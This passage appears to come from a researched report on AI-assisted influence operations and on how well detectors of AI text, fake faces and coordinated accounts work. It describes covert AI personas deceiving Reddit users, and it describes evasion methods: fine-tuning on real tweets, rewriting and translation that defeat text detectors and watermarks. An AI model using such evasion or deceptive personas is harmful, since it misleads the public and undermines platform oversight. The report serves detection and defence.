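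*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' draft paper, reports that about 18% of the AI's comments earned a delta when it tailored them to the other user's age, gender, politics and other traits. A second model guessed these traits from the user's past posts. Untailored comments earned a delta 17% of the time, and comments from a version trained to imitate the forum's successful comments did so 9% of the time. The human baseline was about 3%. The paper also reports that users never said they suspected the accounts were AI.

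These striking results come from real users, but people post on r/changemyview because they are willing to hear the other side, and the forum rewards them for saying so. The human figure came from ordinary commenters, whom the researchers had not randomly assigned to answer the same posts. A delta shows only that someone announced a change of mind, not that it lasted. Tailored and untailored comments performed almost equally well, which is probably the most useful finding for judging state operations because it suggests that elaborate profiles of individual targets may add little.

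The forum's moderators, who learned of the experiment only afterwards, objected that nobody had consented, that their rules banned undisclosed AI, and that the researchers had profiled users and invented traumatic experiences to manipulate them. Reddit's chief lawyer called the study "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm, and that telling users would have made the experiment impossible. The second point is true, but almost any deception would fail if people were told about it. The university issued a warning to the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish the paper formally.

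### A Russian site before and after AI

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, *PNAS Nexus*, 2025) examines DCWeekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet and began using OpenAI's models in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, readers found the AI-assisted articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones.

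This is rare evidence from a real operation, and it fits what investigators have seen elsewhere, which is that AI gave operators more material without making it noticeably worse. It did not make the articles more convincing. The articles' subjects changed along with the method, so the comparison cannot isolate AI's effect on the writing. Researchers also showed the articles to the survey participants, so the survey doesn't measure how many Americans would have come across them on their own.

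### From a conversation to a feed

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Laboratory experiments take care of the first step by paying people to read the message, whereas most fake accounts on social media fail at that step.

The network of invented Americans run from Iran had nearly 80,000 followers. If all of them were real people, and its posts moved them as much as the covert chatbot moved its users, then by a rough calculation about 800 would have changed sides on one policy question. If each follower had instead gone through the open conversation, nearly 17,000 would have changed sides, but a meme page could not hold attentive conversations with 80,000 people.

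Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pieces of digital content differ far more in how much exposure they get than in how persuasive they are, and that 14 minutes of sustained discussion is hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. Their participants had also chosen to take part. A persona on X has to interrupt strangers, who may be hostile or may suspect a bot, and other users can dispute what it says.

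Hiding that AI wrote a message may not make it much more persuasive. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment with over 1,500 Americans in which messages about public policy moved opinions by almost 10 points, whether or not a label attributed them to AI. The experiment did not test labels attributing the messages to a foreign government. Readers might well care more about a foreign government's involvement, which state operators take the most trouble to hide.

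Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that real influence may be harder to achieve. The published cases are consistent with both views, but they are weak evidence that there was no effect at all, because elections have no control group and a one-point shift would fall within the usual error of opinion polls.

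The experiments suggest that operations conducted through private conversation are a concern. The MEK-linked network's private conversations in a real activist's name resembled the experiments more closely than any public post, because the activist's contacts were paying attention. Nobody has measured whether the contacts' opinions changed.

### Harm without changed minds

Some researchers think opinion change is the wrong test. The Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges that posts promoting the International Burke Institute had little reach, but considers the institute, with its papers, index and borrowed experts, a sign of advancing methods. Such a front can be kept online for years in case a journalist or official cites it. The institute has also proved durable. After journalists, including Šlerka (2026) in *International Burke Institute*, investigated it, hackers turned its website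 into a satirical underwear catalogue. CRC, a group that researches online influence, reports in *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) that the institute was publishing again by 2 November.

The hackers said the Social Design Agency, the company behind Doppelganger, built the institute so that Western media would cite it. A leaked proposal by the agency for an Israeli think tank lends this claim some support. There is little sign that the plan worked. The best-documented harm is to the scholars whose names and papers the operators took, and it did not depend on readers believing the sovereignty index.

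The school hoaxes are stronger evidence for this view. Pupils in Peru and Ecuador took part in ceremonies that Russian operators had invented, and two education ministries had to respond. The operators could achieve this without changing anyone's opinion of Ukraine, as long as a few head teachers trusted an email.

Harassment can work with an even smaller audience. In the Chinese campaign that OpenAI described in February 2026, copies of Hui Bo's account made him harder to find on X, which didn't require persuading anyone. The evidence that the campaign silenced other dissidents is weaker, because it comes from the operators' own reports. Anthropic also found the Iranian institutions producing material against the Bahá'í, a persecuted religious minority. Such propaganda can endanger people by encouraging those who already dislike them, even if it changes no one's mind.

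The broadest claim is that fake personas make people doubt everyone they meet online. There is little evidence for this, though it is plausible, and the Reddit users who discovered that they had confided in a machine had good reason to feel that way. One result from Costello and colleagues suggests the opposite: participants exposed to the pro-conspiracy AI did not notice anything wrong, and they reported more trust in AI than those who had heard the case against the conspiracy. Distrust would presumably come from learning about the deception, so publicity could add to it even when hardly anyone saw the networks themselves.

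## How often do detectors of AI text and images get it wrong?

The true positive rate of a detector of AI text or images is the share of fakes that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it wrongly flags. An investigator usually wants to know how likely a flagged account is to be fake, which also depends on how common fakes are.

Let p be the share of accounts that are fake, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate. The share of flagged accounts that are really fake is then:

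pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

Suppose that 1,000 of a platform's 1,000,000 accounts are fake, and that a detector flags 90% of the fake accounts and 1% of the genuine ones. It flags 900 fake accounts and 9,990 genuine ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts are fake. If it flagged only 0.01% of the genuine accounts, there would be about 100 wrong flags, and about 90% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

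The detector with the 1% false positive rate is still useful where fakes are common. If a tenth of the accounts commenting on a post are fake, about 91% of the accounts the detector flags will be fake. It may therefore help someone who already suspects a small group of accounts, even if it is no use for scanning a whole platform.

Very low false positive rates are hard to confirm. A detector with a false positive rate of about 0.03% could, by luck, make no mistakes on 10,000 human texts. In the example, a rate that high would reduce the share of correct flags from 90% to 75%.

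### How text detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model writes by repeatedly picking a likely next token (a word or part of a word), so its text tends to be more predictable than a person's. Binoculars, a free detector, compares how surprising a text is to one language model with how surprising two related models' predictions are to each other. Other detectors, including the commercial detector Pangram, are neural networks trained on many human and AI-written texts to tell them apart. Both kinds produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. With a higher threshold, a detector wrongly flags fewer human texts but misses more AI-written ones.

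Early detectors were poor. OpenAI released one in January 2023 and withdrew it that July, citing its "low rate of accuracy" in an update to *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). DIGIT reports that it caught 26% of AI-written texts, wrongly flagged 9% of human-written ones, and was "very unreliable" on texts of 1,000 characters or fewer. Standard posts on X fall within that range because they are limited to 280 characters.

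Also in 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) reports that the average false positive rate was 61.3% and that 89 of the essays were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The non-native speakers' essays were probably flagged more often because people writing in a second language use a narrower range of words, which makes their text more predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT improve the vocabulary in these essays, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%.

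Later findings on this bias are mixed. The detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), but nearly all social media posts are shorter than that. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The false positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for one of the simplest methods. A platform that chose a detector with a high false positive rate could silence real people who argue about politics in their second language.

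### Long texts in English

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long English texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on about 36,000 documents, such as essays, news and fiction, averaging 751 words. Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose Google model given only a simple prompt, each caught 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none as AI and Gemini flagged one.

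One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but outside evidence is consistent with their findings. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text was online, and it flagged two as AI-generated.

Even with these near-zero error rates, detectors can still be wrong about individuals. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer says a reader accused him of using AI after Pangram marked part of an old post as 100% AI-written. He says he never writes with AI, but he had no way to prove this to the reader, and nobody else can check it.

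Detectors do worse on text that is only partly AI's work. In a smaller sample, the leading closed models detected AI prose in 77% to 81% of the documents where a person had supplied the ideas and AI had written or polished the text. The Hoskins columns, which ChatGPT had polished, were closer to this kind of text.

AI text is also harder to detect when it imitates a particular writer. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, gave AI models five passages by a known author and asked for a new one in the same style. Three commercial detectors missed 10% to 18% of the imitations, although they caught at least 99% of texts written from a basic prompt. The passages were about 500 words long. The agent that copied an Iranian activist had far more of his writing to imitate, but it wrote chat messages, which are usually much shorter.

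### Why short posts are harder

A detector that averages evidence from many tokens gets a fairly stable score, but with only a few tokens, the average can vary widely by chance. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) calculated that a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of 200-token human texts will also flag about 5% of 100-token human texts and 12% of 50-token ones, assuming human writing has the same average score at every length.

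Janga and Zhan then tested the detector Binoculars on real text. With a threshold meant to wrongly flag 5% of human texts at 200 tokens, it wrongly flagged 29% at 10 tokens. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 11% of AI texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59% at 200. The comments generated by the Philippine marketing firm Comm&Sense were mostly ten words or fewer, so a detector like this would have missed most of them. Janga and Zhan recommend that detectors return "not enough text" for texts this short.

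Some researchers already leave out short posts. For *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli collected 38 million Reddit comments and tested only the 9 million with at least 250 tokens.

Commercial detectors do better on short texts. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on texts including product reviews of about 80 words. Pangram wrongly flagged about 0.5% of these reviews, while GPTZero and Originality.ai wrongly flagged around 2%. Jabarian and Imas considered only Pangram suitable for texts under 50 words. They chose each detector's threshold to suit the test texts, so a platform might get somewhat worse results.

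The closest test to a real influence operation comes from *When Detection Fails* (2025), by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko. They had AI models write tweets taking a given position on 11 contentious subjects, including abortion, migration and the war in Ukraine, then mixed them with an equal number of human tweets, so guessing would be right half the time. The detector GPTZero was right 94.5% of the time when the standard version of GPT-4o wrote the tweets. Its accuracy fell to 49% after the researchers trained the model further on real tweets. Even a detector trained on that particular model's output reached only 72%.

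Detectors have improved since then, so these results may no longer hold for the best ones. But the further training was cheap and easy, so a state contractor could do it.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025) reported more encouraging results. A trained classifier could tell AI replies from human ones at least 85% of the time, though replies on X were harder to classify than those on Bluesky or Reddit. If that accuracy meant a 15% false positive rate, the platform in the earlier example would still wrongly flag about 150,000 people.

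### Translation and rewriting

Translation replaces the word patterns that might have shown a text was AI-written. Detectors are also weaker outside English, and many of the operations described earlier wrote in Persian, Arabic, Spanish or Chinese. Visokay and colleagues found that, in a collection of non-English texts, Pangram 4 caught 71% of the AI-written ones, an open version of Pangram caught 36%, and Binoculars caught 15%. The AI texts came from models of around 2023, so these figures may not apply to current models.

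Text that mixes languages also causes false alarms. The open version of Pangram, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of human text, flagged 4.5% of English-only web pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. Ordinary people use translation software too, and its output may look machine-written. Desai and colleagues left non-English texts out of their false positive count because they suspected that some involved machine translation.

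Rewriting AI text can affect detection in much the same way as translating it. Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that Pangram still caught most AI text after a commercial rewriting tool had altered it. But *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of AI-written scientific abstracts after rewriting. The result probably depends on the rewriting tool and the type of text, so a detector that works against one tool may fail against another.

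In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) set their detector to flag only 0.1% of human texts as AI-written. At that setting, it caught 55.5% of the AI texts in a collection where most had been altered in ways that can defeat detectors.

The table applies these published rates to the earlier example of 1,000 fakes among 1,000,000 accounts, assuming that each account posted one text of the kind tested and that only the fakes used AI.

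| Detector and text | T | F | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's withdrawn classifier | 26% | 9% | 260 | 89,910 | 0.3% |
| Binoculars, 10 tokens | 10.5% | 5% | 105 | 49,950 | 0.2% |
| Pangram, 80-word reviews | 99.5% | 0.5% | 995 | 4,995 | 17% |
| NormDetect, mostly altered texts | 55.5% | 0.1% | 555 | 999 | 36% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, long English texts | 97% | 0.01% | 970 | 100 | 91% |

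Only the result in the last row would be good enough for scanning a whole platform. Pangram's 0.5% error rate on reviews comes from one mistake in a sample of 200, so its true rate could be much lower or higher. An investigator can combine many posts from one account to give the detector more text, which should help if the same model wrote all of them.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a hidden pattern that an AI company adds as its model writes. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens (words or parts of words) into a "green" group and the rest at each step, and the model favours green ones too slightly for readers to notice. Anyone with the key can count the green tokens and calculate how likely a person would be to use that many by chance. The company can therefore work out the false positive rate from probability theory, without having to estimate it from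 samples of human writing.

Short posts are a problem here too. If half of all tokens are green at each step, a person has a 1 in 1,024 chance (about 0.1%) of writing ten green tokens in a row, so even a perfect score on a ten-token comment could not meet a 0.01% false positive rate. Translation and thorough rewriting remove the pattern by replacing the tokens that carry it.

Watermarks also work only if the company that runs the model adds them and somebody with the key checks for them. An operator who runs an open-weight model can generate text without a watermark, so a missing watermark is no evidence that a person wrote the text.

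### Fake faces

The position of the eyes gave away the first generation of AI faces more reliably than faulty glasses and collars did. The GAN behind ThisPersonDoesNotExist put the eyes in almost exactly the same place in every picture because its training photographs were all aligned that way. An investigator could overlay the profile photos of a suspected network and see whether the eyes matched.

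In *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World*, Ricker, Assenmacher and colleagues (2024) searched nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures from March 2023 for such faces and found 7,723 (0.052%). They estimated that their method missed about 3% of fakes of this kind and that 1.4% of the pictures it flagged were real. That implies about 100 wrong flags, a false positive rate of roughly 0.0007%. A rate of 1% would have produced about 150,000 wrong flags, far more than the number of fakes.

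The method was this accurate partly because the researchers looked for the output of one well-known generator. They first tried existing detectors, but Twitter processes pictures so heavily that they had to train their own on pictures that had been uploaded to the site.

Yang, Singh and Menczer (2024), in *Characteristics and prevalence of fake social media profiles with AI-generated faces*, used eye position and human checking to look for AI-generated faces in a random sample of about 254,000 active users from June 2023. They estimated that between 0.021% and 0.044% of active users had these faces in their profiles, or around 10,000 accounts active each day. The two studies reached similar results with different samples and methods, which is reassuring. Yang and colleagues also examined 1,420 known accounts with GAN faces and found scams and spam as well as coordinated political amplification,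 so a fake face alone is weak evidence of an influence operation.

Both figures are minimums because neither study looked for faces made by diffusion models. These models can place a person anywhere in the picture, at any angle, and they draw glasses and backgrounds well. DFRLab suggests looking for studio-like lighting, unnaturally smooth skin, irregular patterns in fabric, and mistakes in hands or lettering. These clues are less dependable than eye position, because real portraits can also have perfect lighting and newer models make fewer mistakes. No comparable estimate exists of how many profiles now use diffusion faces.

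### Provenance labels

A provenance label records where a picture came from. Content Credentials, an industry standard, attach a signed record to the image file that can show which AI tool made it. A valid label is strong evidence, because altering the record breaks the signature. But a screenshot is a new file without the record, and many platforms discard the record when they process an upload. Some companies also hide a watermark in the pixels, which survives more handling, though heavy editing can damage it.

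Labels mostly help investigators catch careless operators, such as those targeting Moldova who left the image generator's visible mark on their profile pictures. Operators who run their own image models don't have to add a label. Most genuine photographs online also have no label, so investigators cannot treat an unlabelled portrait as suspicious.

### How well people do

Most people are poor at spotting AI text in short posts. Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people to sort tweets into human and AI-written. Participants were right 61% of the time when the AI tweets came from standard GPT-4o and 54% when they came from the version trained on real tweets, compared with 50% for guessing. In experiments cited by Yang and colleagues, ordinary viewers did no better with faces and could no longer tell GAN portraits from photographs.

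Practice with AI writing tools helps people recognize AI-generated text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that frequent users detect it accurately. But they were judging articles, which give a reader much more evidence than a tweet does.

These tests also differ from real life because the participants knew that some of the material was fake. The Reddit users in the Zurich experiment did not know this, and reportedly none of them voiced any suspicion. But many people on X saw through the 50 pro-UAE personas. They could judge the personas by their odd names and slogans as well as by the style of a single post. This suggests that readers can catch a badly made persona but will usually miss a competent one.

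### Genuine users write with AI too

Even a perfect detector of AI text could not tell covert operations from ordinary use, because people also use AI to correct their grammar, to write in a language they don't speak well, or to save time. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 17 of 40 social media platforms offer their own AI tools, such as writing assistants on Facebook. Visokay and colleagues estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text that AI had written or edited.

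Detectors often flag human writing that AI has polished. When researchers had AI lightly edit human-written scientific abstracts, Pangram flagged between 64% and 80% of them, depending on the period they came from, and GPTZero flagged between 38% and 49%. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) found similar problems with Arabic articles. The flags are correct in that AI did work on the text, but it would be unfair to treat them as evidence that the author is fake.

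If an investigator treats AI text as proof of a covert account, every genuine user who writes with AI becomes a false positive. La Cava and colleagues found that the share of longer comments on r/politics that were very probably AI-generated peaked at 1.28% in September 2023, and that the share reached more than 8% in some other communities. If 1% of the genuine users in the earlier example wrote with AI, a flawless text detector would flag 9,990 of them, the same number that the detector with a 1% error rate wrongly flagged. Better text detection cannot reduce that number, so investigators also need evidence of how the accounts behave and who controls them.

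## How well can fake accounts and networks be detected?

Genuine users also write with AI, so investigators look mainly at how accounts behave and what connects them. A single fake account can pass for a real person, but the operator of a network has to register hundreds of accounts, supply them with material and keep them posting. That work leaves several kinds of traces, though each can have an innocent explanation.

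| Signal | Why it points to an operation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts created in batches | Operators make or buy accounts in bulk | A war or an election brings a rush of new users |
| Shared infrastructure | Reusing servers, email domains or tracking codes saves money and effort | Many unrelated people use the same web host or VPN |
| Synchronised posting | One shift of staff, or one piece of software, runs many accounts | Everybody reacts to the same news |
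| Near-identical text | Operators work from one script | Campaigners and fans copy slogans |
| Unusual follower patterns | Fake accounts follow one another, and few real people follow them | New users have few followers, and activists follow one another to grow |

Platforms can see the phone numbers, devices and internet connections behind an account, while outside researchers usually see only its public posts, posting times and followers. AI mainly weakens detection based on text, because a language model can word the same message in many ways, but it does not supply new phone numbers or servers.

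### Posting times

The Internet Research Agency's staff often posed as Americans but were active during Moscow office hours on both Twitter and Reddit. In *Cross-Platform Production Signatures of State-Linked Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested whether a detector could use such routines to reveal an operation on a platform it had not been trained on. They trained models on Twitter accounts, then applied them to 96 of the agency's Reddit accounts and about 160 ordinary ones.

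Each result is an AUC, the probability that a model scores a random operation account higher than a random ordinary one (guessing would give 0.5). A model that used only the times and types of posts reached 0.94. The best text-based model reached 0.81 without training on Reddit and 0.98 with it. The agency had changed its topics to suit Reddit, where it often posted jokes, but had kept the same working hours.

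A high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. When Tian and Rizoiu set the threshold to flag 5% of ordinary Reddit accounts, different versions of the model caught between 43% and 74% of the Russian ones. The same threshold would have flagged 99% of ordinary Twitter accounts. The ordinary Reddit users who were wrongly flagged posted mostly on weekdays, so many may have been posting from work. AI agents can post at any time, so weekday posting may become a weaker signal as they take over more of the work.

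Synchronised posting is also ambiguous evidence of coordination. In one study, 23 Telegram channels, many of them sharing Iranian news sources, published in the same ten-minute windows more often than chance would predict. But a cluster of cryptocurrency advertisers was just as synchronised. Newsrooms that follow the same events also publish at similar times without sharing staff.

### How coordination detection works

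Coordination detectors look for groups of accounts that behave alike. Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis*, describe the usual steps and their own version of them:

1. **Build a graph.** Each account is a point, and a link joins two accounts that shared the same web address, used the same hashtag, mentioned the same person or reposted the same account.
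2. **Set a threshold.** Most methods delete links that are too weak to mean much. Iannucci and colleagues keep weak links but give them little weight.
3. **Extract clusters.** An algorithm searches for groups whose members have stronger links to each other than to everyone else.
4. **Review by hand.** An analyst reads posts from a sample of accounts in each cluster and decides whether it looks like an operation.

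In their version, each time two accounts act on the same item, the link between them gains:

e^(−βΔt) / (n − 1)

Here Δt is the time between the two actions, n is the number of accounts that acted on the item, and β sets how quickly the weight fades. Suppose the weight halves every ten minutes. If two accounts share a link ten minutes apart and nobody else shares it, their connection gains 0.5. If 1,001 accounts share it, the same pair's connection gains only 0.0005. Popular links count for less because two people can easily share one by coincidence.

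The researchers compared 20 methods on 26 labelled operations. Their own method, which combined four kinds of action, ranked first on a measure of how useful the clusters would be to an analyst, but no method performed best on every operation. For example, methods that looked for accounts reposting the same material failed on the Iranian campaigns. An investigator facing a new operation doesn't know in advance which behaviour to measure.

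Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, tested a newer method on the same operations. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flagged accounts that belong to the operation) with recall R (another name for the true positive rate):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The best median score was 0.62, for accounts that reposted the same posts. The best earlier method had reached 0.39. A score of 0.62 could mean that 38% of the flagged accounts were ordinary ones and that the method missed 38% of the accounts in the operation. Even to get this result, the researchers had to tell the method how many accounts to look for, which a real investigator would not know. When they pooled all kinds of activity, median precision was between 4% and 22%, so most of the flagged accounts were ordinary.

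Finding a dense cluster does not prove that an operation exists, because ordinary people also form dense clusters when they react to the same events and share the same popular posts. Under one definition of chance, the theory predicted that ten of the test cases would be undetectable. The method still found a significantly dense cluster in all ten, but none of these clusters contained significantly more of the operation's accounts than a random selection would have.

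The researchers also calculated how strong coordination must be for a practical method to find a small group. They gave each pair of accounts a score that averages zero if the two act independently, and rises as their timing becomes harder to explain by chance. A group of k accounts among n becomes detectable when its average score exceeds roughly:

√n / (k − 1)

That is about 2 for 50 fake accounts among 10,000, and about 20 for the same 50 among 1,000,000. The real operations averaged between 0.4 and 3.4, depending on which coincidences the researchers attributed to chance. Such a detector is therefore much more likely to work on the accounts discussing one topic than on a whole platform. It could easily miss a network as small as the 35 accounts from Iran that posed as Americans.

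### The Botometer dispute

Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, was for years the best-known tool for finding bots on Twitter. Its developers trained it on accounts that people had labelled as bots or humans, and it used more than 1,000 features to score each account from 0 to 5. Many researchers counted every account above 2.5 as a bot.

Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, tested the bot-detection tool Botometer on accounts known to belong to real people. In April 2018 it classified 47% of the members of the US Congress on Twitter as bots. By May 2019 the share had fallen to 0.4%, possibly because the politicians had been added to the training data. The tool still flagged 12% of Nobel laureates and 36% of the staff of dpa, a German news agency. It also classified 61% of one collection of real bots as human.

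Gallwitz and Kreil then checked accounts that the tool had flagged in actual research. One study had counted almost 198,000 bots among accounts that tweeted about vaccines. Of the 121 they could examine, 116 belonged to humans and showed no automation, and the other five were automated but harmless. They also repeated a study of accounts that followed German political parties. The original study had reported that 9.9% were bots, but the same threshold now gave 51.8%. They examined 109 of the flagged accounts and found none that met the usual definition of a bot.

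They object on theoretical grounds that the method is circular. As with text detectors, the right threshold depends on how common fakes are, which is what these studies were trying to measure. A researcher who expects many bots can choose a low threshold and so classify many accounts as bots.

*Social Bots* (2023), a guide that recommends Botometer, accepts part of this criticism. It warns against arbitrary thresholds, because one account can mix automatic and manual posting. It advises researchers who want accurate results to label a batch of accounts from the discussion they are studying and train a detector on those.

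The critics were right about the false positives but went too far when they wrote that they had yet to see a credible malicious social bot. Russia was developing its Meliorator bot farm that year. The critics checked accounts' posts and conversations by hand for traces of automation, a method that would be less reliable today because a language model can now converse like a person.

### Operations a detector has not seen

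Published accuracy figures for detecting accounts driven by language models look excellent. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile details with scores from two AI text detectors and the order in which each account posted, reposted and replied. It measured how far that sequence could be compressed, since repetitive behaviour compresses well. The detector was right 98.46% of the time on one dataset and 97.50% on another.

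However, one of the datasets, BotSim-24, comes from a simulated social network. The other, Fox8-23, contains real bots, but researchers first noticed them because some had posted ChatGPT's refusal messages by mistake. A carefully run state persona would be harder to detect. Even if the detector were 98.46% accurate elsewhere, with the same error rate for real and fake accounts, it would wrongly flag about 15,000 people in the earlier example of a million accounts.

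Detectors usually perform worse on new operations. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured this on Twitter campaigns from several countries, using equal numbers of operation and ordinary accounts. Detectors trained and tested on the same state's campaigns had F1 scores between 0.84 and 0.92. Those trained on one state's campaigns and tested on another's scored between 0.52 and 0.55, barely better than guessing.

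They also tested six published detectors on an unfamiliar state's accounts:

| What the detector examines | Familiar operations (F1) | Unfamiliar state (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each account separately (four detectors) | 0.83–0.89 | 0.44–0.65 |
| Connections between accounts (two detectors) | 0.89–0.92 | 0.70–0.79 |

Connections between accounts probably transfer better because every network has to coordinate somehow, whereas the habits of individual accounts vary from one operation to the next. More varied training also helps. The study's basic detector scored 0.43 on an unfamiliar state after training on one campaign and 0.62 after training on twelve.

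An earlier test had much better results. *Unraveling the Web of Disinformation* (2024) reports that a detector trained on the Internet Research Agency's accounts found about 94% of 25,667 accounts from other campaigns. It wrongly flagged at most 11 of 629 ordinary accounts, or about 1.75%. The detector used different features and was tested on a different set of ordinary accounts, and either difference could explain the better results. The method also did badly when trained on some small campaigns, including one with only three accounts.

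All these tests depend on past takedowns, because an account is usually labelled a "state operation" only after a platform has caught it. If platforms mostly catch careless operators, detectors learn to recognize careless operators and score well when tested on others like them. Iannucci and colleagues suspect something like this in their own data. The simplest timing tests worked best, which suggests that the labelled accounts made little effort to blend in. Accounts that hid better may be missing from the data.

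The ordinary accounts used for comparison can distort results too. For the datasets on the 26 operations, researchers chose these accounts by hashtag and date and collected at most 100 posts from each on those dates. A detector may therefore be relying partly on differences in how the two groups were collected. *Beyond Content* (2026) also found a small group of labelled Reddit accounts that its detector consistently misclassified, perhaps because they were cover profiles that behaved like ordinary users.

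The data are also old. The 20 campaigns in Tian and Rizoiu's test of unfamiliar operations come from data Twitter released between October 2018 and February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Detectors trained on these data have learned the patterns of human troll farms and simple automation.

### What platforms remove

The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, tests platforms by buying fake engagement and watching what happens to it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes the latest test, run from September to November 2025. The centre spent a few hundred euros on likes, comments, shares, views and followers, which came from about 30,000 fake accounts.

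| Platform | Fake engagement still online after four weeks | Fake accounts gone after five weeks |
|---|---|---|
| X | 43% | 82% |
| YouTube | 56% | 55% |
| TikTok | 68% or 83% (the report gives both) | 4% |
| VKontakte | 70% | 96% |
| Facebook | 79% | 39% |
| Instagram | 84% | 22% |
| Bluesky | 100% | 55% |

On average, the platforms removed 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. VKontakte, a Russian platform, deleted almost all the fake accounts but left most of their engagement in place.

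The centre also reported a sample of the fake accounts, as an ordinary user might, and no platform removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok, the only company to discuss the findings with the centre, removed the fake activity from the posts the centre had shared with it but left similar activity on others. TikTok could evidently remove fake activity once it was pointed out, but failed to find it on its own.

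The centre bought engagement only for non-political posts, and elsewhere the bots mostly promoted cryptocurrency scams and other commercial material. The test therefore doesn't measure how well platforms catch state operations. Platforms have specialist teams for those, which may do better. But thousands of accounts selling likes in bulk should be easier for automated systems to spot than a few carefully written personas.

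### Real users flagged by mistake

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that about one in ten of the company's removals was a mistake, with precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. These figures count posts of all kinds, from nudity to scams, rather than accounts. Meta does not appear to publish an error rate for takedowns of influence operations. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives in late 2025.

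Botometer flagged people who had done little to look suspicious. More than a fifth of the accounts in the German sample had tweeted only once. One belonged to a woman who had asked Microsoft for help with her account and never got a reply. Other people had shared their progress in a mobile game. The vaccine sample included paediatricians, a former World Health Organization director and people who had reposted an appeal for a blood donor for a sick dog.

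Such mistakes only distort the figures in a study, but people can lose their accounts when a platform makes them. Real communities can also lose their Pages or groups when a covert network joins them or takes them over. Meta changed its rules in 2025 to help uninvolved communities stay online in these cases. Operators can also exploit mistakes. The Chinese law enforcement teams described earlier reportedly filed false complaints to get dissidents' accounts removed, so a platform that acts on weak evidence would make their work easier.

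Meta faces complaints both that it wrongly disables accounts and that it misses influence operations. In March 2026 it said that its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews its moderation decisions, would examine how it disables accounts. Three months later, Combs (2026) reported in *Iranian content at centre of potential inquiry by Meta Oversight Board* that users were accusing the company of missing Iranian state-sponsored influence. Changing the threshold for disabling accounts reduces one of these errors but increases the other, so reducing both requires better evidence.

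### Proof of personhood

Another approach is for users to prove that they are people, so that platforms don't have to guess. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials". An issuer, such as a government office, would check that an applicant was a real person who had not already enrolled, then give them one digital credential. The holder could use it to open accounts without revealing their name. A platform could limit how many accounts each credential supported, so an operator with many AI personas would need many real people's credentials to give them all accounts.

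The main objection is privacy, because a system that checks everyone's identity could help governments track anonymous critics. The proposal would address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a credential is valid without revealing whose it is. Each platform would see a different pseudonym for the same person, so platforms could not link their records, and the issuer would not learn where anyone used the credential.

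This answers the fear of tracking if issuers and platforms build the system as designed, but it doesn't fully answer the fear of exclusion. A government could refuse credentials to its critics, and some people lack the documents to apply. Several independent issuers would help, but one person could then collect several credentials.

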